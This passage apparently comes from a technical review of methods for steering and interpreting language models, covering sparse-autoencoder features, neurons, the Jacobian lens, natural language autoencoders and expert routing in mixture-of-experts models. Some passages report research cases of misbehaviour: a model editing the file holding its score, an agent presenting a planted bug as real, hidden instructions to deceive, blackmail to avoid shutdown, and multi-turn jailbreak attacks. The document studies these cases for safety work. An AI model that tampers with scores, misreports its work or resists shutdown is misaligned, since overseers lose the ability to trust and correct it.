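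The same approach would not have worked for answers that get stuck in a loop. Some features rise sharply during endless repetition, and turning them up makes a model repeat itself. But they are also active when a user asks the model to repeat a question, so they cover more than the concept the developers want to remove, and penalising them would damage a useful ability. The developers instead used such a feature to generate bad examples. During reinforcement learning, they turned it up for one attempt in each group so that the model regularly got a low reward for looping. Repetition fell faster and further than in ordinary training. An earlier plan to generate good answers by steering had failed because steering could not supply correct multi-step reasoning and made the text less fluent.

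### Cleaning up a learned vector

A developer does not have to choose between a learned direction and a catalogue. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, start with texts that show a concept and texts that do not, encode their activations with an SAE, and give every feature a score:

score = |mean value with the concept − mean value without it| / (sum of the variances within the two sets)

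They multiply the values of the highest-scoring features by 10 to 100 and leave the others unchanged. Then they decode the features, add the error back, and compute a concept vector from the new activations in the usual way.

Suppose the difference between messages with home addresses and messages with office addresses consists of 2 units of an address feature and 1 unit of an unrelated feature that happens to be slightly more common in the first set. Multiplying the address feature by 10 reduces the unrelated feature's share of the difference from a third to a twenty-first. The method is less helpful if nearly every message with a home address is about a delivery, because the delivery features then also score highly and the method amplifies them too. But the developer could read the labels of the chosen features and remove the delivery features, which she cannot do with a plain difference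 of means.

Zhao and colleagues report that cleaning raised the success of steering on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by 4 to 16 percentage points across six concepts. The largest gain was for left-leaning political speech, where the difference of means changed 20 per cent of answers in the desired way before cleaning and 36 per cent after it. However, their results show a smaller gain of 2 points for corrigibility, which is a single answer, since each concept had only 50 test prompts. On Gemma-2-2B, seven of twelve comparisons improved, four stayed the same and one got worse. The researchers also tried up to 35 combinations of factor and number of features for the cleaned vectors, but did no such search for the plain ones. The larger gains probably reflect a real benefit, but some of the small ones could be luck.

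### Neurons as a ready-made catalogue

A neuron, in this debate, is one hidden unit of an MLP. Qwen3-8B has 12,288 of them in each of its 36 layers. In models of this kind a neuron reads the residual stream with two vectors, a gate *g* and a second vector *u*, and computes

*a* = SiLU(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*)

SiLU is close to zero for very negative inputs and leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged. The gate therefore largely determines whether the neuron responds, and the second vector helps determine how strongly and with which sign. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector *w* by its activation *a* and adds the result to the residual stream. If *w* is (1, −2), an activation of 3 adds (3, −6) and an activation of −1 adds (−1, 2).

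An MLP's full output is the sum of these contributions, *a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + …, which has the same form as the output of an SAE's decoder. Unlike an SAE, this decomposition needs no separate training and has no error term. But it covers only what the MLPs add, while an SAE on the residual stream also covers what attention adds.

Researchers once studied neurons directly, but some turned to SAEs because many neurons respond to inputs with no obvious connection. One neuron in an early image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers scored how interpretable the neurons in a one-layer language model were, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. The same year, a project at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

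Superposition seemed to explain this, since unrelated concepts may arbitrarily share a neuron in a model with more concepts than neurons. If so, studying single neurons more closely would never help, and something like an SAE would have to separate the concepts first. Two other observations also favored moving away from single neurons. Representations appeared to change from one layer to the next, so a neuron in layer 10 might not be comparable to one in layer 20. Facts also seemed to be spread over many neurons, with no single place to read or edit them.

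### The case for going back

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its own evidence. Cammarata and Chris Olah found the standard example of superposition in 2019, in which an image model seemed to spread a car feature across a set of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no second published case. The last layer of that image model had almost no interpretable neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

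From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures of jobs grew from one source. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one accepts as a single job.

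In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, answer the old objections differently. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model activates on two unrelated kinds of text, questions about a password-cracking program and questions about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. The automatic description of the texts that activate the neuron does not mention this name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

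They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. On facts, they partly agree with the objection, because making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can use them to see how the model recalls it.

Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports more direct measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. From a description alone, a judge model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage,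 though the comparison with random text made this test easier than it sounds. In a harder test, replacing a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description undid 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

These results come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models, which measured how many neurons each model had to keep on a token to stay within the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The post notes that Tigges and colleagues left one always-active expert out of their count. With that expert included, Goodfire's model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons.

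In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which chooses the experts. An expert's neurons look selective partly because the router sends them similar tokens. These findings mean that in a larger model a handful of well-described neurons accounts for less of what happens on any one token, though they don't show that single neurons are hard to describe.

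### Reading and steering with neurons

If neurons are interpretable, a developer can use them to monitor and steer a model without training anything. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), also by Shone and Dunlap, tests this in open models. An AI agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using the passages that activate them most, their automatically generated descriptions, and a translation of their output vectors into words. Shone and Dunlap then read the neurons' activations to detect harmful text, and added the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream to steer the model.

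The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered about as well as trained methods. The "John" example suggests why neurons might be better at steering than at detection. Adding that neuron's vector has a predictable effect because it promotes "John", but the neuron is an ambiguous detector because it responds to both password crackers and Gospels. Similarly, a neuron that adds "Street" could help the office assistant avoid addresses in general, but it could not distinguish a customer's home address from an office address.

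The *Neuron Persona Library* shows that strongly steering a single neuron can change what a language model says it is. For each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons, it records the model's answer to "Who are you?" with the neuron's output vector added to the residual stream and, in a separate run, subtracted from it. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4 per cent, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. For example, it answered "I am a smallpox virus" when the vector of one layer 7 neuron was added.

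These pushes were large. They started at 1.25 times the typical length of the residual stream, and the creators reduced them only if the reply was incoherent. An AI model sorted the replies, and no person has checked its labels. The library is useful for finding candidates, but it covers only the question "Who are you?", and a neuron that changes the answer may do something else when the assistant is writing to a supplier.

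## Turning words directly into internal settings

Learning a direction requires examples of the concept, and someone has to build, label and search a catalogue. Some researchers think developers should need neither when they can already describe what they want in words. A language model takes in and produces text, so words must connect to its activations somehow. A method that traces this connection could turn a word or a whole sentence into a vector without labelled examples for each new concept.

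The unembedding matrix is an obvious place to start because it has a row for every token. Galeone and colleagues used two of these rows to build a vector for suppressing code-block markers, but they applied it only in the last few layers. The rows are much less reliable for earlier layers, where the same concept can have different coordinates.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which corrects for this difference. A change to an activation *h* at a middle layer passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer vector *z*, both at the same token position and at later ones. For a small enough change, the effect is proportional to the change, and a table of numbers called the Jacobian describes it. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which the *i*th number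 in *z* changes as the *j*th number in *h* changes.

Every text has its own Jacobian, which mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever that text happens to use the concept for. To isolate the general tendency, the researchers average over 1,000 excerpts of ordinary text:

*J* = average of ∂*z*(same or later position) / ∂*h*(position)

Including later positions matters because a concept in the middle of the model may affect a word that comes several tokens later.

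The final score of a token is the dot product of its unembedding row *u* with *z*. (This ignores the rescaling before the last step.) Replacing *z* with its approximation *Jh* gives

score ≈ *u* · (*Jh*) = (*uJ*) · *h*

so *v* = *uJ* is the token's vector at the middle layer. It points in the direction in which a small change raises the token's score fastest, on average. For example, suppose *J* turns an activation (*a*, *b*) into (*b*, 2*a*), and the unembedding row for "Street" is (1, 1). The score is then 2*a* + *b*, and the vector for "Street" is (2, 1). Using the unembedding row itself would give both numbers equal weight, although the first has twice the effect.

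Once a developer has *J* for a layer, she has a vector in that layer for every token in the vocabulary. In tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten excerpts were enough for the lens to outperform older methods of the same kind.

To read an activation, a researcher multiplies it by *J* and applies the model's usual final steps, which produces a ranked list of words. When Sonnet 4.5 processes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an audit in which Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. As it wrote the false values, "manipulation" appeared in the list.

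### Swapping one word for another

The researchers also use the same vectors to change activations. Their main method is a swap, which measures how much of each of two words' vectors an activation contains and exchanges the amounts. Suppose the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" is (0, 1, 0), and the activation is (5, 1, 7). The swap produces (1, 5, 7). The third number stays the same because it belongs to neither word. If the two vectors overlap, the method first finds the combination of them that best fits the activation.

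After this swap, Sonnet 4.5 gave the number of legs as 6 instead of 8. On 50 factual questions with an unstated intermediate step, swaps produced the answer that fitted the new step 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that later layers use "spider" to work out "8". If the "spider" vector just contained some of the "8" vector, both swaps should work at the same depth.

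One swap can also change several kinds of answer. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent that the model named. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded at double strength. Most failures involved words whose vectors were only weakly present before the swap. Number swaps did especially badly, either because the model handles small numbers some other way or because the vectors for number words do not match how it represents them.

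The researchers compare these results to global workspace theory, an account of the human brain in which a small amount of information is available to many separate processes at once. They estimate that about 25 of the word vectors are meaningfully active at a time, and that together these explain less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

The part of a concept's vector that word vectors can rebuild is small, but it has a disproportionate effect on what the model can report. For each concept, the researchers recorded the activation after "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the resulting vector into a part that 16 word vectors could rebuild and a remainder. The first part held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. When the model had silently chosen a sport, for example, a swap using this part brought the new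 choice into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. An equally large swap using the remainder did so in 5 per cent, and a swap using pure word vectors did so in 88 per cent. Most of a vector made by subtracting means can therefore have little to do with whether the model can name the concept.

Other behaviour hardly depends on the word vectors. When the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model identified the language as French. Asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten most active word vectors at each position, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on questions with an unstated step almost to zero but barely affected multiple-choice tests and sentiment classification.

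This is a serious limitation for control. Copying a line from a customer's record into a letter may be more like continuing a Spanish passage than naming its language. If so, removing the vector for "address" would change how the office assistant answers questions about addresses but wouldn't stop it from copying a customer's address into a letter.

Results from the lens also give a reason to be careful with prohibitions. When the researchers asked models to copy a sentence without thinking about a particular concept, the concept appeared in the word list about as often as when the prompt merely mentioned it. Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant to the task kept it off the list much more effectively.

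### Training what the model would say

If a model works with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts in that situation, even if nobody asks it to say anything. The researchers tested this prediction with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

1. They ran Haiku 4.5 on 10,000 tasks and cut each attempt off at a random turn.
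2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They gave the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection that applied the relevant ones to the task.
4. They deleted the principles from the prompt and trained the model to produce the reflection without them. The training covered only the reflection, not the actions before it.

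In the tests after training, nobody interrupted the model or asked it to reflect. One test used 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one itself. The model had to write a progress summary, which a grader scored from 0 (admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real). Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. In 100 role-play scenarios with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, the average score on a similar scale fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

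Many theories would predict that writing about honesty makes a model more honest, so the improvement alone is weak evidence for the workspace account. A removal experiment provides more specific evidence. After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the lens's lists. When the researchers removed the vectors for 176 such words, the trained model's score on the planted-bug test rose to 0.22, while the untrained model's stayed at 0.25, so almost all of the improvement on that test depended on those vectors. On the role-play test, removing 63 vectors raised the trained model's score to 0.23 and the untrained model's to 0.48. The gap between them only shrank from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of the improvement on that test came from something else.

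This method lets a developer link a written principle to a model's internals without anyone choosing a vector. However, it permanently changes the weights and offers no setting for adjusting the strength of the effect.

### What single words leave out

The lens gives little usable information in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few it mainly shows the next token. Some of its lists make no sense even in the layers between. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model after Anthropic invited him to comment, so the method is not specific to Claude.

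Averaging over unrelated texts is still a crude way to find a concept's direction, and errors in that direction do more harm when it is used to change a model than when it is used to interpret one. Someone interpreting a model can ignore a stray word in a list, but a developer who subtracts an imprecise vector removes only part of the concept. Subtracting more of it to compensate also pushes the model further in whatever wrong direction the vector contains.

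Experiments that remove the vectors for certain words and then let the model write freely are also hard to interpret. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It normally never does, and its lists contain "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the vectors for these and related words, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Perhaps the model had behaved well because it had recognised a test. But the vectors also affect which words the model writes. If removing them makes it harder to write "this looks fictional", the model may reason differently from then on, whether or not it had recognised the test.

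The most obvious gap is that the lens has vectors only for single tokens. "Blackmail" shows up as the fragment "black", and "home address" has no vector. Even if "home", "address", "customer" and "supplier" all appear in the list, the list does not show whose address it is or who is about to receive it, and the office assistant's rule depends on both.

The paper's "template lens" extends the idea to longer words. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude writes short passages that stop just before the word would appear. The researchers average the model's activations at the end of these passages and compute

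*t* = (Σ + *λI*)⁻¹(*μ*word − *μ*)

where *μ*word is the average for the word, *μ* is the average for all the words, and Σ describes how activations vary across the passages. Multiplying by the inverse discounts whatever varies a lot anyway. The small term *λI* keeps the calculation stable.

Sadeghi and Becker found that this kind of correction can improve a probe while making it worse for steering, so the template vectors also needed to be tested in swaps. Replacing the vector for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, while the vectors for the names' first tokens failed to do this. The success rate was roughly constant for words of one to four tokens. But the method takes a few hundred runs of the model per word, and someone has to choose the vocabulary in advance. It also relies on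 examples again, although a model writes them.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) derives a direction for each candidate phrase from the phrase's text alone. It then compares that direction with an activation to measure how well the activation supports the phrase.

### Translating whole descriptions

A developer usually starts with a sentence or a paragraph, not a word. One option is to train a hypernetwork, a network that produces settings for another network, to turn that description into a vector. HyperSteer, from 2025, adds an output layer to a language model and trains both to turn a written prompt into a steering vector for the residual stream. After training, it needs only one run to produce a vector for a new description. Unlike the Jacobian lens, which computes its vectors from the steered model's responses to small changes, a hypernetwork has to generalise from the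 descriptions it trained on, so it could produce a poor vector for an unfamiliar concept.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, name HyperSteer as the closest precedent for one half of their own method. A natural language autoencoder translates in both directions. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a token and writes a description of it. A second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description and produces an activation. Training tries to minimise

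average of |*h* − reconstructor(verbalizer(*h*))|²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. Neither needs concept labels. Both first train on text summaries, because without this step some descriptions became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

The finished autoencoders explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced this figure only slightly, so the reconstructor relies mostly on their ordinary meaning rather than a private code. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds evidence from word analogies that the mapping from activations to language is compositional.

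The descriptions can be useful even without steering. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

However, the descriptions contain many false claims, and further training does not make these less common. A description of a text about Korean history might name a king the text never mentions. General themes are more reliable than details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens.

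### Editing a description

To steer with a natural language autoencoder, a developer edits the description of an activation, runs both versions through the reconstructor, and adds the difference:

*v* = reconstructor(edited text) − reconstructor(original text)

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the description at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house" in the description, then added the difference at that single token. This worked about half the time, and some of the new endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

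The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers took five descriptions of one token in the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty" in each, and averaged the resulting vectors. Adding this average at that token made the model give odd numbers much more often, and more often than adding a random vector did. The edit only reversed the meaning of the rule, so the model still had to work out which numbers to avoid.

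In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) tested whether an edit can also change a general habit. Models that reason in writing often stop to check their work, in paragraphs that begin with words like "Wait". Vitenko trained an autoencoder for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. The autoencoder's descriptions usually end with a prediction of what comes next, so he replaced that ending with a fixed prediction, either that the solution would continue or that doubt would follow. He then added the resulting vector once, at a low strength, and counted how often the next paragraph began with doubt.

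Where the model had originally continued directly, it expressed doubt 8.8 per cent of the time without steering, 35.1 per cent with the doubt edit and 6.5 per cent with a random vector. Where it had originally written "Wait", it expressed doubt 96.5 per cent of the time without steering, 74.2 per cent with the continue edit and 94.1 per cent with a random vector. The edits therefore had the effects their wording suggested only at low strength. At higher strengths, even the control edits suppressed doubt.

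Vitenko then averaged the continue edits from 35 places in one worked solution and added the resulting vector at paragraph breaks in new problems. On 1,319 grade-school problems, the model wrote 45.8 per cent fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points. On an easier subset of these problems, random vectors of the same size left the answers the same length or made them longer. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 7 points and the model switched into Chinese in 37 per cent of its attempts, a side effect no one would expect from the edit.

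The doubt edit gave a very different result at the same 35 places. Its averaged vector did not measurably increase doubt at any of three strengths, whereas reversing the continue vector nearly doubled doubt at the lowest strength. The doubt and continue vectors were almost at right angles, even though the two edits have opposite meanings. The vector also depends on the exact wording of the text. Five paraphrases of the continue text gave vectors with an average cosine similarity of only 0.754, where 1 would mean the same direction. A developer therefore has to test each vector, even when the sentence behind it is clear.

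The descriptions may not have contributed anything. Vitenko did not try giving the reconstructor two handwritten sentences, one about checking and one about continuing, without a description of a real activation. That would be simpler and might work just as well. His autoencoder was also much worse at rebuilding activations for written reasoning, where it explained 30 per cent of the variance, than for web pages and chats, where it explained 63 per cent.

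Some checks catch mistakes, so a developer would want to remove only the unnecessary ones. Vitenko built one vector from checks that had left a correct answer unchanged and another from checks that had corrected a wrong one, and the two vectors pointed in almost the same direction. A probe could predict fairly well whether a useful check was about to start. But using the probe to switch the steering off at those moments made the model no more accurate than switching it off at random, and saved fewer tokens.

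## Choosing which experts run

Steering vectors control a model by adding to its activations. Mixture-of-experts models, which include many large models, can also be controlled by changing which parts of them run. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, in place of one large one, and a router picks a few of them to process each token. Developers adopted this design to save computation. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and runs 8 per layer for each token, so it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time.

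If certain experts are tied to a behaviour, a developer may be able to change that behaviour by changing when they run. She does this by editing scores that the model already computes, without changing its weights.

### How the router chooses

For each token, the router takes the dot product of the activation with one learned vector per expert. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The layer keeps the *k* experts with the highest probabilities and, in many models, divides those probabilities by their sum to get gate weights. The layer's output is then

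output = *g*₁*E*₁(*x*) + *g*₂*E*₂(*x*) + …

where *E*ᵢ(*x*) is what expert *i* computes from the activation *x*, *g*ᵢ is its gate weight, and the sum includes only the experts that run.

Suppose a layer has four experts with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and *k* is 2. Only the first two run, with gate weights of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. Some models also have shared experts, which run on every token regardless of the router's scores.

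### Forcing experts on and off

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, find experts using contrasting pairs of inputs, much as others find steering vectors. Their method, SteerMoE, counts how often each expert runs:

difference = (share of tokens on which it runs in set 1) − (share in set 2)

An expert that runs on 30 per cent of tokens in the first set and 10 per cent in the second has a difference of 0.2. The developer promotes the behaviour in the first set by activating the experts with the most positive differences and deactivating those with the most negative.

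She does this by editing the logarithms of the router's probabilities. To turn an expert on, she sets its score to the highest score in the layer plus a small margin, such as 0.01, and to turn one off, she sets its score to the lowest score minus the margin. The model then applies its usual softmax and selection.

In the example, forcing the fourth expert on changes the probabilities to about 0.34, 0.21, 0.10 and 0.35. The fourth expert now runs instead of the second, and the first and fourth have gate weights of about 0.5 each. These weights are nearly equal because the margin is small. A much higher score would have given the fourth expert nearly all the weight. Forcing the first expert off instead would leave the second and third running, with weights of 0.67 and 0.33.

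Those last weights assume that the model divides by the sum. Some models don't, and their weights would be the new probabilities, about 0.55 and 0.27. *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (2026) shows that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, depends on whether the remaining weights follow the rule used in training. At 25 per cent deactivation, perplexity was about 8 to 24 under that rule and substantially higher under others.

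Fayyaz and colleagues first used SteerMoE to make models rely on a supplied document rather than on memorised information. Each pair of prompts asked the same question, once after a passage containing the answer and once alone. They counted expert use only on the words of the question, so differences in wording could not explain which experts they found. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, steering raised accuracy from 28 to 45 per cent on a test where the right response is to notice that the documents disagree, and from 81 to 97 per cent on one where the document contradicts a known fact. Accuracy on an ordinary reading test stayed at 95 per cent. The smaller OLMoE model gained 2 to 12 points on three of the five faithfulness tests, stayed level on one and lost 3 points on the other.

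For safety, each pair contained a harmful request followed once by a stock refusal and once by a harmful answer. The two responses use different words here, so some of the experts the method picks may only handle the phrasing of refusals. Activating the "safe" experts still raised the share of safe responses from Mixtral, an older open model, from 66 to 80 per cent on a set of 100 malicious instructions. All the models continued to answer harmless questions that contain alarming verbs, such as "How to capture precious moments?"

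However, counting how often experts run is a crude way to choose them. *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity Identifying Safety-Sensitive Experts in Sparse MoE LLM* (2026) found in five architectures that this frequency does not reliably indicate how much suppressing an expert changes the model's behaviour.

### Shortening a model's reasoning

Vitenko shortened a small model's reasoning by editing descriptions of its activations. In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) shortened reasoning by switching off experts. They had GPT-5.5 label almost 79,000 sentences and clauses from Qwen3-30B-A3B's solutions to maths problems as planning, execution, restatement, fact, reflection or conclusion. They then trained probes to identify these behaviours from a single token.

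A probe on one layer's 128 router scores reached an average F1 of 0.61, compared with 0.66 for a probe on the 2,048 numbers in the residual stream and 0.10 for always guessing the most common label. A probe that combined router scores from nine layers matched the residual stream probe. In a test on whole segments, the router scores still worked well after the researchers dropped the first five tokens, so the signal did not come only from opening words like "Wait".

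The experts tied to a behaviour were also fairly consistent across subjects. The researchers used one dataset to pick ten experts for each behaviour, then used those experts to rank segments from five other datasets covering maths, code, science, general knowledge and common sense. At one late layer, the experts ranked a segment with the behaviour above one without it 77 per cent of the time on average, where chance is 50 per cent. The figure was 86 per cent for reflection but only 63 per cent for execution.

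Wang and colleagues steered with SteerMoE's rule for pushing scores up or down. In all 16 combinations of four models and four benchmarks, the number of tokens fell, by a median of 30.4 per cent, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.5 percentage points. Switching the same number of random experts made the output longer in 14 of the 16 cases, and a prompt asking for brevity saved fewer tokens in all of them. The researchers chose the experts separately for each benchmark, using other, similar problems, so the results do not show that one set would work on every benchmark.

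On 100 maths problems, suppressing 200 planning experts shortened the reasoning by 22 per cent. The models tend to reach an answer early and then check it repeatedly, and each new check begins with a plan. Suppressing the reflection experts, probably the obvious way to reduce excessive checking, made the reasoning 5 per cent longer, and suppressing the execution experts made it 52 per cent longer.

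The researchers tested this explanation by returning to 314 points after a model's first answer and letting it continue with and without its planning experts. Without steering, its next plan was as likely to try a new angle as to wrap up. When they suppressed the planning experts, the model still planned, but wrapping up was about six times as common. The label "planning expert" therefore describes well when these experts run, but it doesn't reliably predict what happens without them. A single AI judge assigned the labels, and the researchers report no check of its agreement with people.

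### Optimising a mask

SteerMoE's counts don't record the order of events in a conversation, and its edits force an expert on or off for every token, even where that is unsuitable. *MASCing* (te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems.

1. They record every expert's router scores, token by token, for prompts that lead to the desired behaviour and prompts that do not.
2. They train a small network that reads these scores in order and predicts the behaviour. It serves as a smooth stand-in for the model, whose own choice of experts changes in jumps.
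3. They freeze this network and use gradient descent to find a mask, with one number per expert, that makes it predict the desired behaviour when they add the mask to the scores. A penalty on the size of the entries keeps most of them small.
4. They set entries smaller than 0.1 to zero and add the mask to the real model's scores while it reads the prompt. The router works normally while the model writes its answer.

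The edit is

new score = old score + *α* × *σ* × mask entry

where *σ* is the typical spread of scores in that layer and *α* is the strength. Unlike forcing, this takes account of the router's own preference. In the earlier example, adding 1 to the third expert's score multiplies its probability, relative to the others, by about 2.7. That raises 0.15 to 0.41, enough to beat the second expert's 0.3. On a token where the third expert started at 0.05 it would reach only 0.14 and still not run.

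One mask defended models against conversations that spread a harmful request over several turns. Averaged over seven models, the share of conversations with no harmful response rose from 52.5 to 83.9 per cent. Against an attacker that adapted to the replies and knew about the method, the share rose from 30.7 to 74.3 per cent in the three models tested. Another mask raised the share of political questions on which four models took no position from 31.8 to 75.4 per cent. In these cases, the models usually said they had no personal opinion and then gave neutral information.

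These masks have side effects. The defensive mask raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts by an average of 3.3 percentage points, and both masks lowered accuracy on three general tests by an average of 3.8 points. The useful range of strengths is also narrow. At a strength of 1.5, Phi-3.5-MoE, a Microsoft model, withstood 20.1 per cent of the conversations, far fewer than with no mask.

SteerMoE reached 58.4 per cent on the same multi-turn test. When te Lintelo and colleagues found experts with their own method but forced them on or off, they got 69.0 per cent, so a good part of their advantage seems to come from the gentler edit. The choice of experts also matters, since moving the defensive mask's entries to other experts left the two models tested worse defended than they were without a mask.

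Predicting behaviour accurately was not enough to find the right experts. Shuffling the tokens before training the small network lowered its accuracy by only 1.7 to 8.0 points, but lowered the success rate of the resulting masks by 16.6 to 49.6 points. A mask can also lead the network to predict a change in behaviour that doesn't happen in the model. Without the penalty, the political mask for Qwen3-30B-A3B kept 5,083 of 6,144 entries and had almost no effect on how often the model took sides.

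### An expert for time words

The closest match between an expert and a nameable concept comes from very small models. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained models of 76 to 84 million parameters on Wikipedia text. Qwen3-30B-A3B is nearly 400 times as large. Each model has 8 layers with 1,024 experts per layer, and each expert reads one direction and writes one direction. Such an expert is more like a neuron than like the experts in large models, which are whole MLPs.

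The router gives every expert a position in a 64-dimensional space and picks the experts whose positions point most nearly the same way as the token's. To find out what an expert does, the researchers multiply its writing direction by the unembedding matrix. One expert in the last layer promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier". To steer, they add an expert's position to the token's and rescale the result:

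new position = normalise(old position + strength × expert's position)

Pushing the router towards a "temporal" expert in this way raised the total probability of time words from 0.17 to 0.49. Across 44 varied prompts, the probability rose in 98 per cent of cases.

Steering had much less effect on other concepts. Steering towards a military or a legal expert raised the probability of matching words by about a fifth, and towards a social expert by 3 per cent. Blocking a geographic expert lowered the probability of place names by 23 per cent, while blocking a number expert had no effect because it rarely ran on the test prompts. Only about 15 per cent of the experts had a single clear meaning. Combining experts from the same layer also weakened the effect. Steering towards time words alone raised their probability by 567 per cent. Adding a geographic expert from the same layer cut the increase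 to 41 per cent, while adding a number expert from another layer cut it only to 513 per cent.

### Concepts, token types or tasks?

Studies of larger models disagree about what experts specialise in. According to Fayyaz and colleagues, Mixtral's developers found no clear experts for sources such as biomedical papers and thought syntax influenced routing more than subject did, but OLMoE's developers found experts for scientific writing and code. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026) reports that steering by domain outperformed fine-tuning and required no training.

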